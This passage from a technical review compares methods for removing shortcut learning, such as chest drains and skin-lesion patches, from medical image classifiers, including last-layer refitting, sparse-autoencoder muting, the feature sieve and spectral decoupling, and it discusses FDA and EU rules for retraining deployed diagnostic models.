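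The two rows for malignant lesions are odd. Before the refit, the network caught as many cancers with a patch as without, whereas Nauta and colleagues found that sensitivity fell sharply when they inserted patches. After the refit, the network caught more cancers with a patch than without. Every patch on a malignant image had been pasted in, in both the refitting and test sets. The new final layer may therefore have learned to recognise the pasting, which would be a new shortcut of the kind Ahsan and colleagues warn about.

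Le and colleagues then examined the final layer, where DFR had set 96% of the weights to zero, leaving roughly 80 of the 2,048 features. Heat maps for single neurons suggested three types. Some responded to the patch or the image border, and DFR had switched these off. Others responded only to the lesion. The third type responded to the lesion in images without a patch but shifted to the patch in images with one, and DFR had kept some of these.

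DFR can still work when features mix the lesion and the patch. In the two-number example, the refit can subtract one number from the other because each is a sum of lesion and patch. But a neuron that switches from responding to the lesion to responding to the patch contains no information about the lesion when a patch is present, so no choice of weight can recover it.

Le and colleagues caution that the heat maps may be inaccurate, and they don't claim that the result extends beyond this dataset. They leave open whether logistic regression is too crude to pick out the right neurons or whether the encoder never learned the core features well enough.

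### Using features from every layer

If the encoder discards useful evidence before its last layer, the refit could draw on earlier layers too. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) concatenated the features from all layers and fitted a classifier to them on balanced data, with a penalty that drives the weights of useless features towards zero. They kept only the features with the largest weights and trained a new final classifier on these, again with balanced data.

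| Collection | Worst group, DFR | Worst group, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0 | 88.6 |
| Waterbirds | 92.8 | 90.9 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 67.3 | 69.7 |

The 2.4-point gain on skin lesions could be chance, because the results of both methods varied by about two points between training runs. Most of the selected features came from the later layers. With unbalanced data, more came from the early layers, which Hameed and colleagues attribute to strong shortcut features there. Earlier layers therefore seem to add little to DFR, at least on these images.

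### Separating the features before removing one

Ahsan and colleagues, three of whom had also written the critique of DFR, developed a method that addresses the mixed neurons directly rather than giving each neuron a new weight. It first re-expresses the representation in units that each stand for fewer things, then removes the units that respond to the shortcut.

An *autoencoder* is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Here the input is the representation of an image, x, and the first layer turns it into a longer list of unit activations, h. The second layer, called the decoder, uses h to produce a reconstruction, x̂. A *sparse* autoencoder also learns to keep most of the activations at or near zero. Averaged over the training images, it minimises:

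‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ|hⱼ|

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises activity, with λ set to 0.7. The loss is therefore lowest when the autoencoder reconstructs each image accurately with few active units. Patches occur beside many kinds of lesion, so one unit for patches gives a lower loss than a separate unit for every combination of patch and lesion. In the two-number example, the ideal autoencoder would have one unit for L and one for P.

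Training the autoencoder takes no group annotations. The next four steps do:

1. For each annotated image, record a 1 if it contains the shortcut and a 0 if it doesn't.
2. For each unit, calculate the Pearson correlation between this record and the unit's activation. The correlation is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they have no linear relationship.
3. Rank the units by correlation and set the top 1% to zero for every image. Ahsan and colleagues call this *muting*.
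4. Let the decoder rebuild the representation from the remaining units, and pass it to the original final layer.

In the example, muting the unit for P turns both z₁ and z₂ into L. The old weights, 2 and −1, then give a score of 2L − L = L, so the patch no longer affects it. Muting one of the encoder's own neurons would not have removed the patch's effect. With z₂ set to zero, the score would be 2L + 2P, and a patch would count as evidence of cancer.

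The method doesn't change the classifier's weights, so Ahsan and colleagues describe it as requiring no retraining. But the developer has to train the autoencoder, and every future image has to pass through it.

Replacing a model's representations with sparse autoencoder features can lose information. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) found that sparse autoencoders reproduced at most about 94% of the variance in the representations of large medical image models. Ten units kept up to 87.8% of the performance on downstream tasks, which is impressive for so few, but a 12% loss would matter in a diagnosis.

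*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) hypothesises that the usual way of training sparse autoencoders itself rewards shortcuts instead of features that generalise. Its modified training improved a standard score for removing spurious correlations by 7.5 to 11.8 points in two of the settings tested.

### Accuracy by number of labels

Ahsan and colleagues compared muting with DFR and with SUBG, the balanced-sampling method that discards images. They gave each method 25, 50, 100 or 200 annotated images from each of the four groups. The skin images again came from the ISIC archive. About half of the benign lesions and 0.5% of the malignant ones had patches beside them, so the worst group is malignant lesions with patches. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

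| Images and network | Method | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet50 (ERM 33.5) | DFR | 20.6 | 30.3 | 58.4 | 73.0 |
| | SUBG | 27.7 | 38.4 | 61.6 | 58.1 |
| | Muting | 74.9 | 74.8 | 74.6 | 74.8 |
| Skin, AlexNet (ERM 38.6) | DFR | 47.0 | 52.2 | 58.4 | 66.1 |
| | SUBG | 45.2 | 53.1 | 59.7 | 66.5 |
| | Muting | 52.8 | 54.1 | 56.5 | 58.9 |
| Waterbirds, ResNet50 (ERM 67.9) | DFR | 78.4 | 80.6 | 83.3 | 83.4 |
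| | SUBG | 59.0 | 61.6 | 56.1 | 76.2 |
| | Muting | 83.3 | 83.5 | 82.9 | 83.6 |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet (ERM 20.2) | DFR | 58.4 | 56.0 | 58.2 | 57.0 |
| | SUBG | 53.1 | 67.1 | 71.6 | 72.1 |
| | Muting | 41.2 | 48.1 | 50.7 | 50.3 |

The first block is the strongest evidence for muting. With 25 labels per group, muting more than doubled ERM's accuracy in the worst group, while DFR lowered it. Muting also raised average accuracy across the groups from 71.6% to 83.0%.

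The difference makes sense because DFR discards the final layer that ERM fitted to the whole training set and fits a new one to predict the diagnosis from only 100 images. Muting keeps the original layer and uses the 100 images only to find the units that respond to patches. With that many images, only about 1% of units unrelated to patches would reach a correlation of 0.23 by chance, so a unit that responds strongly to patches stands out. Adding more images hardly changes the ranking of the top units.

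But muting depends on such units existing. With AlexNet, an older network, muting led on skin lesions only up to 50 labels per group. Both other methods were ahead at 100 labels and led by more than seven points at 200. On Waterbirds, also with AlexNet, both beat muting at every label count, and SUBG's lead reached 22 points. According to Ahsan and colleagues, results are stable when specific units clearly encode the shortcut, as with ResNet50 on the skin images. Muting worked on both datasets with ResNet50 but did poorly on both with AlexNet, so the network seems to matter more than the kind of shortcut. A developer can't tell in advance whether a network will have units that clearly encode the shortcut.

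There is also some reason to doubt DFR's poor results with few images. Le and colleagues used the same archive, the same type of network and 60 images per group, and their DFR model recognised 98.6% of the malignant lesions with patches. In the newer study, DFR recognised 30.3% with 50 images per group and 58.4% with 100. The two studies prepared their data differently, and the pasted patches may have made the earlier test too easy. But the large gap suggests that DFR's results depend heavily on the setup, and that muting's lead over a carefully tuned DFR could be smaller.

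The test set contained 100 images per group. An accuracy of 75% on 100 images has a margin of error of about eight points, so the difference between muting (74.8%) and DFR (73.0%) on the skin images at 200 labels could easily be chance. The 54-point gap at 25 labels is far too large to be chance. The published standard deviations are mostly below two points, but they describe variation between training runs, not the uncertainty from having so few test images.

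Ahsan and colleagues also varied the share of muted units. Accuracy rose sharply at first and then stayed level until they had muted more than 70% of the units. They take this as a sign that the autoencoder separates shortcut and core features cleanly. But if the sparsity penalty keeps most units at zero for almost every image, muting them would have almost no effect, and the plateau would be weak evidence of clean separation. Counting the units that are ever active would show whether this is the case.

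### Labels from a single class

Muting can also work with annotated images from only two groups. For the skin lesions, Ahsan and colleagues used only benign ones, with and without patches, so 25 labels per group meant 50 annotated images in total. With ResNet50, worst-group accuracy was between 74.2% and 74.6% at every label count, about the same as with all four groups. With AlexNet, it was one or two points lower than with all four.

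One class is enough because the ranking only has to identify which units respond to a patch. All the annotated lesions are benign, so a unit can't rank highly just because it detects cancer. DFR can't use such a set because a classifier can't learn to recognise malignant lesions from benign ones alone. The two-group version therefore suits the original archive, which has no malignant lesions with patches.

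The two-group version would also require much less searching for chest drains. In the invented collection, reading 125 pneumothorax images would turn up about 25 without a drain and more than enough with one. At ten seconds per image, that takes about 20 minutes. Finding 25 drains among patients without a pneumothorax would take another 1,250 readings, which this version avoids.

Using patients with a pneumothorax requires fewer readings but risks removing evidence of the disease. Doctors are more likely to drain a large pneumothorax than a small one, so among these patients a unit that measures how far the lung has collapsed may correlate with drains and be muted. Using patients without a pneumothorax avoids this problem, but the developer then needs the 1,250 readings.

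The experiment also used far more than 50 annotated images in total. Ahsan and colleagues had a separate balanced validation set of 800, with 200 per group, and another 400 for testing. They argue that the plateau makes a validation set unnecessary for choosing how many units to mute. That's reasonable where the plateau exists, but a developer also has to choose the autoencoder's size and the strength of its penalty.

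Muting greatly reduces the number of labels needed to repair a model, but not the number needed to test whether the repair worked. Testing requires images from the rare groups, and the AlexNet results show why a developer shouldn't skip it. If validation and testing needed 300 images from each group, the invented collection would be too small, since it has only 200 untreated pneumothoraces and 180 drains without a pneumothorax.

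A program could supply some of the missing annotations. *SpurCon* (2026) uses a large pretrained encoder and a few examples chosen with expert guidance to predict which images contain the shortcut, then trains a model to rely less on that shortcut. It reports better results and shorter training times than earlier methods on three datasets, two of them medical. Predicted labels could also help rank units for muting, where a few errors would probably do little harm, but the labels would be a poor basis for the final test.

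Ahsan and colleagues didn't compare muting with its two closest alternatives. The first, from Pahde and colleagues, removes a single direction from the representation. Like muting, it takes few annotations and leaves the weights unchanged, but it needs no autoencoder. The second recalibrates the scores for each group and doesn't require access to the representation. Until someone tests all three on the same images, it's unclear how much the autoencoder contributes.

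## Retraining a model already in clinical use: the United States and European rules

Suppose a company has sold a pneumothorax detector to 200 hospitals, and one of them discovers that the detector relies on chest drains. Ahsan and colleagues object that retraining often needs new labels or images. Before release, obtaining them is an ordinary development cost. After release, the company must also prove that the repair works and find out whether it may legally sell the repaired model.

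### What the hospital can do alone

The manufacturer holds the weights and the training images and is legally responsible for the design. The hospital can audit the detector or stop using it. In the United States, a hospital must also report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and it can report other faults voluntarily.

The hospital can probably help other hospitals most by sending the company its audit results and, if privacy rules allow, the images, because the company lacks X-rays of untreated pneumothoraces. But the company can't use the same images both to repair the model and to test it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects test data to be independent of the training data and generally to come from different sites. If the company trains on this hospital's images, it has to find its test cases elsewhere.

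### When a repaired model needs a new submission

Nearly all radiology AI devices in the United States reach the market through a *510(k)*, a submission showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. According to *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint with data up to April 2026, the FDA recently denied a petition to exempt computer-aided detection from this review.

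A company needs a new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or if it makes a major change to the intended use. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how to apply this rule. A significant improvement counts as much as a deterioration. For a software repair, the main questions are:

1. Does the company intend the change to affect safety or effectiveness significantly, for example by reducing a known risk? If so, it probably needs a new 510(k).
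2. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, or only return the device to the specifications of the most recently cleared version? If so, it probably doesn't.
3. Does the change create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared version doesn't adequately control, or does it require a new safeguard against such harm? If so, it probably needs one.
4. Could the change significantly affect clinical performance? If so, it again probably needs one.

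The first question seems to settle the chest-drain case, because a missed pneumothorax can kill a patient and the repair is meant to reduce the number missed.

The company might argue that it is only restoring the performance it originally promised, but the strength of that argument depends on the specification. If the specification gave an overall sensitivity of 80%, the model from the invented collection that responds only to drains still meets it, so there is nothing to restore. The argument would be stronger if the specification had included a sensitivity for untreated cases and a later software fault had lowered the model's sensitivity for those cases.

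The FDA requires a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety, even if every test succeeds. A company that decided not to submit has to reconsider if a test gives an unexpected result. It also has to compare each new version with the last one the FDA cleared, not with the last update, so several small changes can add up to one that needs review.

### Smaller repairs are changes too

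It would be convenient if muting units, recalibrating the scores or refitting the last layer avoided review, but these repairs probably don't.

The FDA treats any software modification as a design change, even if the manufacturer calls it a patch or a "tweak". The company has to test and document it whether or not it needs a new 510(k). *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024; reissued August 2025) asks manufacturers which parts of a model they plan to modify. One of its examples, "only a certain set of coefficients", describes refitting a last layer quite well. Muting adds an autoencoder to the device, and recalibration adds a formula and a new input, the patient's drain status. Last-layer refitting, muting and recalibration have the same purpose as full retraining, so the first question above has the same answer for all of them.

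A smaller repair may still need less testing. Suppose the detector also reports pleural effusion and an enlarged heart, and each finding has its own weights in the last layer. If the company refits only the pneumothorax weights, or recalibrates only that score, the other two scores stay the same for every image. Full retraining can change all three scores, and so can muting, because it alters the representation that the findings share. The FDA asks companies that retrain only part of a device how they will make sure the other functions are unaffected, which is much easier to show after refitting the pneumothorax weights than after muting units. Muting needs the fewest drain labels in some experiments, but that advantage could disappear if the company has to retest every other finding.

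### Getting approval for a change in advance

A company can avoid a separate submission for each update by including a *predetermined change control plan* in the original submission. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019 and Congress authorised it in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The plan has three parts.

**The description of modifications** lists the planned changes. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. The company has to state whether software or people will make the changes, how often, and whether every hospital will receive the same version. For the pneumothorax detector, one entry could be retraining the model on more X-rays of the same kind to raise its sensitivity.

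**The modification protocol** sets out how the company will make and check each change. It covers data collection and labelling, retraining, performance tests and the release of the update. The company fixes the pass marks in advance and compares the new model with both the original and the most recent version. If the new model fails and the company can't resolve the problem, it must record the result and withhold the change.

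**The impact assessment** compares the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of new bias. It also covers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect.

If the FDA authorises the plan and the company follows it, the company can release the update without another submission. In one of the agency's hypothetical examples, software checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. The manufacturer can retrain the software to find more of these tubes because the plan describes that change. But it needs a new submission when it uses the same images to teach the software to detect pneumothorax, even though the new function is just as accurate.

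The retraining method also has to match the plan. In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but needs a new submission because it has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. This could easily happen with pneumothorax. A company that had promised to take its labels from radiologists' reports might discover how unreliable those labels are and have radiologists read the images instead. It would then no longer be following its plan, even though the new labels would be better.

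### A shortcut that nobody foresaw

A plan may work even for a shortcut that the company doesn't yet know about. Whether it works depends on the plan's pass marks and on the range of remedies it allows. For example, a plan that allows retraining on more X-rays would also allow retraining on more X-rays of untreated patients.

The pass marks are the bigger problem. A plan might reasonably require that specificity fall by no more than two percentage points. In the invented collection, the company would then have to reject the model that recognises the collapsed lung, because its specificity is 95%, three points lower than that of the model that responds only to drains.

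The same plan could also allow a failed repair to be released. For example, a retrained model might still detect every pneumothorax with a drain but now also detect 10% of those without one, raising its overall sensitivity from 80% to 82%. If the plan requires only a measurable rise, the company can release the model even though it still misses nine out of ten untreated patients.

A better plan would set a pass mark for each important group of patients. The FDA encourages this by asking which high-risk subgroups the company will test and how it will notice changes in their results. It also asks how the company will respond to "previously unknown risks". The company could answer with a general procedure to follow if monitoring finds that the model has low sensitivity in one group. It would collect a set number of images from that group, retrain with balanced sampling, and release the model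 only if results improve for that group and don't become much worse for any other.

It is unclear whether the FDA would consider the procedure above specific enough, since none of the agency's worked examples concerns a shortcut. The procedure at least specifies the method and the test, whereas a promise to repair whatever goes wrong would clearly be too vague. A manufacturer could find out before submitting its plan, because the FDA lets companies discuss a draft with it first.

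The company also has to foresee what kind of remedy it will need. Balanced sampling changes only how often each image appears in training. Group DRO changes the loss function, and muting adds a component, so the plan would have to describe either one. If it doesn't, adding the remedy after discovering the drains would probably require a new submission, because the FDA expects most changes to the plan to need one.

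### How many devices have a plan

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that the researchers see this as a possible missed opportunity and think unidentified barriers are holding manufacturers back.

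According to more recent figures in the radiology preprint, the FDA had cleared 170 devices with plans across all medical fields by April 2026, a total that appears to include devices without AI. Of these, 34 were radiology AI devices, or about 4% of the 870 different radiology AI devices on the FDA's list. The number is growing, as the FDA cleared 22 of the 34 in 2025 alone. Still, most hospitals that find a shortcut today will find it in a device without a plan.

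The public summaries of the 34 plans mostly mention retraining on new data, compatibility with more equipment and improvements to the algorithm. None describes continuous performance monitoring or a predefined drop that would trigger retraining. The full plans may include these, because manufacturers can leave trade secrets out of the summaries. But a hospital can't find out from the public documents whether its supplier would notice a shortcut.

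### The European rules

Two laws apply to the detector in the European Union. Under the Medical Device Regulation, independent organisations called *notified bodies* assess all but the lowest-risk devices before sale. The manufacturer must tell its notified body about planned substantial changes to its quality system or its range of devices. For devices in the highest-risk classes, it also needs approval for any change that could affect safety or performance.

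The term *significant change* matters most for older devices. Manufacturers may continue to sell many devices certified under earlier EU directives until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk class, provided that they make no significant change to the design or intended purpose. To make such a change, a company first needs a certificate under the new regulation, which gives it a reason to postpone even repairs that would help patients.

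The AI Act adds the term *substantial modification* for a change after release that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the intended purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented don't count. This exception resembles the American plan and has the same weakness with unknown shortcuts. The Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, has no equivalent exception, so a change that the AI Act exempts may still need the notified body's approval.

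Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. These duties apply to a detector already on the market by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that knows its detector relies on a shortcut therefore has some incentive to fix it before that date.

European law also limits what a hospital can do if it obtains the weights. Under the AI Act, a user who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the duties of its provider. The Medical Device Regulation has a similar rule for anyone who modifies a device in a way that may affect its compliance. A hospital that refitted the last layer would probably become responsible for the result. An exemption covers devices that hospitals make and use in-house, but one of its conditions is that no equivalent product on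 the market meets the patients' needs. It is less clear whether applying a different threshold to patients with drains, without changing the software, counts as modifying the device.

### What it costs to validate the repair

The FDA's guidance doesn't estimate how much work validation takes, but the invented collection allows a rough estimate. Suppose the repaired model detects 80% of untreated pneumothoraces. A test on 100 such cases would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and a test on 400 would reduce it to about four. The company decides on 400 images for each of the four groups, all from hospitals that contributed no training data.

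If the disease labels already exist, finding 400 pneumothoraces without a drain requires looking through about 2,000, and finding 400 other X-rays with a drain requires looking through about 20,000. At ten seconds per image, this takes 61 hours. Three radiologists then read each of the 1,600 selected images to confirm the diagnosis, which takes another 80 hours at a minute per reading. At $100 an hour, the total is about $14,000.

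The estimated cost is far more than that of computing time, but it's small for a company with 200 customers. The estimate leaves out making agreements with the hospitals that supply the images, preparing the submission, waiting for a decision and installing the update at every site. For a model already in use, these are probably the larger burdens, and none depends much on whether the company retrained the whole network or adjusted a few weights.

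The estimate also assumes that stored images are enough, as they often seem to be. HealthDay (2026) reports a study of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices, of which only 2.5% had links to registered prospective trials. If the FDA asked for a trial with new patients, the cost would be much higher.

Each hospital may also want to check the new version on its own patients. At a minute per X-ray, the 2,500 readings needed to find 50 untreated pneumothoraces would cost a hospital about $4,200, or $420 if written reports reliably identify the pneumothoraces. If all 200 hospitals did this, the total would be between $83,000 and $830,000, at least six times what the company spent on its own readings.

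## The feature sieve: suppressing features because they are simple

Like Just Train Twice, the last family of remedies is meant to work without the developer annotating the shortcut. Its premise is that shortcuts are often easier to learn than signs of disease. A printed letter, for example, looks much the same in every X-ray, while pneumonia varies. A training program could therefore detect and suppress whatever a network learns most easily, even if the developer doesn't know what it is. Ahsan and colleagues consider this risky in medicine because a simple feature can also be evidence of disease.

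### Networks that use only the simplest feature

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of neural networks to rely on the easiest predictive feature and neglect harder ones. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured it on artificial data in which they knew exactly how simple each feature was. Each example was a list of 50 numbers, any one of which was enough to determine the class. The simple number was positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut-off separated them. For each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands along the number line, so separating them took four cut-offs.

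The researchers tested which numbers a trained network used by shuffling a number's values among the test examples, which broke its link with the class. Shuffling the simple number reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 harder ones at once made no difference, and the result was the same with 249 harder numbers. But when the researchers removed the simple number, the same kinds of network learned the harder ones and classified every example correctly.

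Networks behaved the same way on pictures of a handwritten digit above a vehicle, either a 0 above a car or a 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

In a further experiment, the simple number indicated the correct answer for only 95% of the examples, while the harder numbers always did. The networks still relied on the simple number and reached about 95% accuracy, so a network can rely on a less accurate feature because it is easier to learn. Neither averaging several networks nor training on inputs altered to mislead them solved the problem.

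Shah and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer behaves this way on a simplified version of their data. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) extended the proof to a broader class of data, but not to deep networks.

These findings seem to conflict with the success of Deep Feature Reweighting, which works only if the encoder has learned the core feature too. Tiwari and Shenoy (2023) offer a partial explanation in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*. They trained an ordinary network on digits paired with vehicles and tested what a simple classifier could predict from each layer. The early layers encoded the vehicle to some extent, but the later layers kept only the digit. This may be why refitting the last layer failed for Kirichenko and colleagues when the digit always predicted whether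 the vehicle was a car or a truck.

### How the sieve works

Tiwari and Shenoy reasoned that removing simple features from the early layers would leave the later layers free to learn harder ones. Their method, SIFER, adds a small auxiliary network that tries to predict the label from the output of an early layer. If it succeeds, that layer must already contain a predictive feature that takes little further processing to use. Training repeats four steps:

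1. The main network learns from a batch of images in the ordinary way.
2. The auxiliary network learns to predict the same labels from the early layer's output. The program doesn't pass its gradient back to the main network, so the auxiliary network can use only what the early layers already produce and can't cause them to produce more of it.
3. After a fixed number of batches, the program freezes the auxiliary network and adjusts only the early layers, pushing the auxiliary output towards the same probability for every class.
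4. Ordinary training resumes, and the auxiliary network starts learning from whatever predictive features remain.

The third step minimises a *forgetting loss*. With n classes, and p_c as the auxiliary network's probability for class c, it is:

−(1/n) × Σ log(p_c)

With two classes, the loss is 1.97 for probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, and reaches its minimum of 0.69 when both are 0.5. The target has to be a uniform output rather than a wrong one. If the auxiliary network were always wrong, reversing its answers would make them right, so the early layers would still contain the feature.

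The developer never specifies a feature to erase, only the settings below. The main network has four blocks of layers.

| Setting | Values tried | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the auxiliary network | after block 1, 2 or 3 | how complex the erased features can be |
| Depth of the auxiliary network | 1 to 9 | the same |
| Weight of the forgetting loss | 0.1 to 100 | how strongly the program erases them |
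| Batches between forgetting steps | 10 to 90 | how often it erases them |

A fifth setting controls how fast the auxiliary network learns. The best values for these settings varied widely between experiments (the weight of the forgetting loss was 3 in one and 75 in another), so a developer would have to search for them again with each new collection.

### Erasing a feature doesn't guarantee a better one

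Tiwari and Shenoy tested the sieve on coloured digits, where colour is a simpler feature than shape, and on digits paired with vehicles. In both datasets, the two features always indicated the same class during training. The table shows each network's accuracy on test images where only one feature was informative, with chance at 50%.

| Images | Method | Simple feature only | Harder feature only |
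|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | ERM | 92.2 | 57.0 |
| Coloured digits | Sieve | 58.1 | 99.5 |
| Digits and vehicles | ERM | 100 | 58.1 |
| Digits and vehicles | Sieve | 48.9 | 62.4 |

On coloured digits, the sieve worked as intended. On the other collection, it erased the digit but hardly improved recognition of the vehicle. Shah and colleagues had shown that a network can learn to tell these cars from trucks, but removing the easy feature wasn't enough to make this network learn the hard one well. A network could have the same difficulty learning a faint sign of disease.

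The three-year-old results on natural photographs were more consistent. All these networks started from weights trained on ImageNet. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Collection | Validation images | ERM | Sieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human activities | same correlation as in training | 35.3 | 65.8 |
| Human activities | all break the correlation | 51.9 | 72.1 |
| CelebA | accuracy averaged over groups | 70.3 | 89.0 |
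| Animals in new surroundings | include the new surroundings | 75.9 | 86.2 |

In the activities collection, climbers, for example, appear on rock in the training images and on ice in the test images. On some collections, the sieve only narrowly beat the best competing method that uses no annotations, by 1.4 percentage points on activities with ordinary validation images and by 0.1 points on CelebA.

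### The validation set decides what to erase

Tiwari and Shenoy acknowledge that a simple feature may be the best one available, so they choose the sieve's settings by validation error instead of always erasing as much as possible. In their controlled experiments, they could direct the sieve towards colour or shape just by changing which of the two predicted the label in the validation set.

This partly answers Ahsan and colleagues, because the sieve doesn't reject a feature on simplicity alone. But it again requires outside information, as the proof by Lin and colleagues would suggest. For CelebA, the researchers averaged validation accuracy over groups defined by hair colour and sex, which requires a group annotation for every validation image. For activities, the sieve did six points better with validation images that broke the correlation.

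With ordinary validation images, the sieve still gained 30 points over ERM on activities, so outside information isn't always necessary, but a developer can't count on doing without it. In the invented collection of X-rays, the model that responds only to chest drains has the higher overall accuracy, so validation by that measure would favour settings that let the model keep relying on the drain.

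### A simple sign and a subtle shortcut

Two invented cases show when suppression could harm patients. Both start with a network that detects pleural effusion from the white area fluid produces at the base of the lung. This feature is easy to learn and gives the right answer for 90% of X-rays at any hospital.

In one case, the collection contains no shortcut. The sieve erases the white area, and the network then relies on a subtler sign, the blunted angle between the diaphragm and the chest wall. In the other case, effusion patients at this hospital are often too ill to stand straight, so their chests are slightly rotated. A network can detect the rotation only from the position of the collarbones relative to the spine. It does not use the rotation at first, just as Shah and colleagues' networks did not use harder features that were more reliable than the simple one.

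| Feature the network uses | Accuracy at this hospital | Accuracy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| White area (no sieve) | 90% | 90% |
| Blunted angle (sieve, no shortcut) | 80% | 80% |
| Rotation (sieve, subtle shortcut) | 97% | 50% |

Without a shortcut, the sieve lowers validation accuracy by ten points, so the developer weakens it or turns it off. The search has wasted some computing time but harmed no patients. With the subtle shortcut, the sieve raises validation accuracy by seven points, so the developer keeps a model that no longer uses real evidence of disease and does no better than chance at other hospitals. Validating on images in which rotation didn't predict effusion would prevent this, but someone would first have to suspect rotation and annotate it.

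The sieve may also erase a simple sign of disease if the shortcut is equally simple, because its settings determine only how complex the erased features can be. Doctors drain effusions too, so a model may use the drain as a shortcut. If the auxiliary network can detect both the drain and the white area of the effusion from the same layer, the sieve may erase both.

A network may easily learn a shortcut that people find hard to see. Contrast and sharpness are easy to overlook but affect every pixel, so even the first layers could detect them. The sieve might therefore remove some shortcuts that nobody could mask or inpaint.

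### How early a network recognises a chest drain

Tiwari and Shenoy didn't test the sieve on medical images, but *Beyond Distribution Shift*, by Murali and colleagues, examines whether medical shortcuts are simple in the sense the sieve requires. It measures how easy an image is by its *prediction depth*. At each layer of a trained network, a program finds the training images whose representations are most similar to the image's and predicts the label most of them have. The prediction depth is the earliest layer after which this prediction no longer changes.

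The researchers first paired images, one above the other, as in the earlier digit and vehicle experiments. The upper image was the shortcut and always matched the label in training. When the upper image was harder than the lower one by this measure, the network still classified at least 98% of test images correctly after the researchers blanked out the upper image. When the shortcut was easier, accuracy usually fell to about 50%. In one case it was 69%, but varied by 20 points between runs.

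Murali and colleagues conclude that a shortcut does harm only if it is easier to learn than the core feature, and that the same shortcut can be harmless for one network and harmful for another. This may be too optimistic for medicine, because the core feature in their paired images was almost perfectly predictive, so a harder shortcut would not have improved the network's predictions. Signs of disease on an X-ray are seldom that reliable, and a network may use a harder shortcut when those signs are inconclusive.

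They then trained a network on the NIH chest X-rays to detect pneumothorax. Its average prediction depth was 53 on a set in which every diseased patient had a drain and 75 on a set in which none did. Both sets included the same healthy patients. This supports the premise of the sieve, although treated pneumothoraces tend to be larger, which may explain part of the difference.

A developer could use prediction depth as an early warning of shortcut learning. For the pneumothorax network, many images already had a prediction depth of 4 or 40 after one pass through the training set, and the number of images at each of these depths hardly changed afterwards. Heat maps showed that the early layers responded to drains and irrelevant artefacts. In networks trained on COVID-19 or pneumonia collections that mixed images from different sources, most predictions settled within the first four layers.

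The warning requires no group annotations and little computing time, but a person has to interpret it. The researchers treat early peaks as suspicious because pneumothorax is difficult to detect, even for radiologists. For a disease with an obvious sign, an early peak might be legitimate.

### Limiting confidence instead of erasing features

*Spectral decoupling* is a gentler way to counter simplicity bias. In ordinary training, an image that the network already classifies confidently has little influence on the weights. If the drain alone raises the probability of pneumothorax to 99.3%, the image's influence is proportional to 1 − 0.993 = 0.007, so the network learns almost nothing from that X-ray about what a collapsed lung looks like.

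Spectral decoupling adds a penalty for extreme scores:

prediction loss + (λ/2) × score²

The score here is the network's output before conversion to a probability. With λ = 0.01, raising the score of a diseased case above about 3.4, or a probability of 97%, adds more to the penalty than it removes from the prediction error. Easy features therefore can't keep raising scores indefinitely, which encourages the network to learn other features too. The method doesn't erase simple features, so the network should be less likely to lose a simple sign of disease than with the sieve.

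Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging*, tested spectral decoupling on images of prostate tissue. They cut small squares out of 25% of the benign training images and 2.5% of the cancerous ones, then tested the networks on images with squares cut from every cancerous image and no benign one. Sensitivity was 52% with ordinary training and 72% with spectral decoupling, compared with 83% for a network trained without the spurious correlation.

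However, the simple penalty above had no effect in this experiment. The improvement came from a version with four settings, which the researchers tuned on the test images. Small changes to these settings greatly reduced the improvement. The researchers present the result only as a demonstration that the method can influence which features a network learns.

The simple penalty did better on ordinary prostate images, raising accuracy by 0.35 points on test images from the same hospital and scanner and by 9.5 points on images from a hospital in another country. At least part of this gain probably came from reducing the effect of differences in tissue staining, because standardising the stain colours raised the accuracy of the ordinary networks by 7.5 points.

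On COVID-19 X-rays, Pohjonen and colleagues used the four-setting version and compared two training sets. In one, positive and negative images came from similar sources. The other added more than 100,000 negative images from a single hospital, so that a network could do well just by recognising the source. The table shows the AUROC on an external collection. (The paper's text lists the two methods in the wrong order, but states clearly that spectral decoupling scored higher.)

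| Training images | Ordinary training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| Similar sources | 0.778 | 0.812 |
| One hospital's negatives added | 0.711 | 0.747 |

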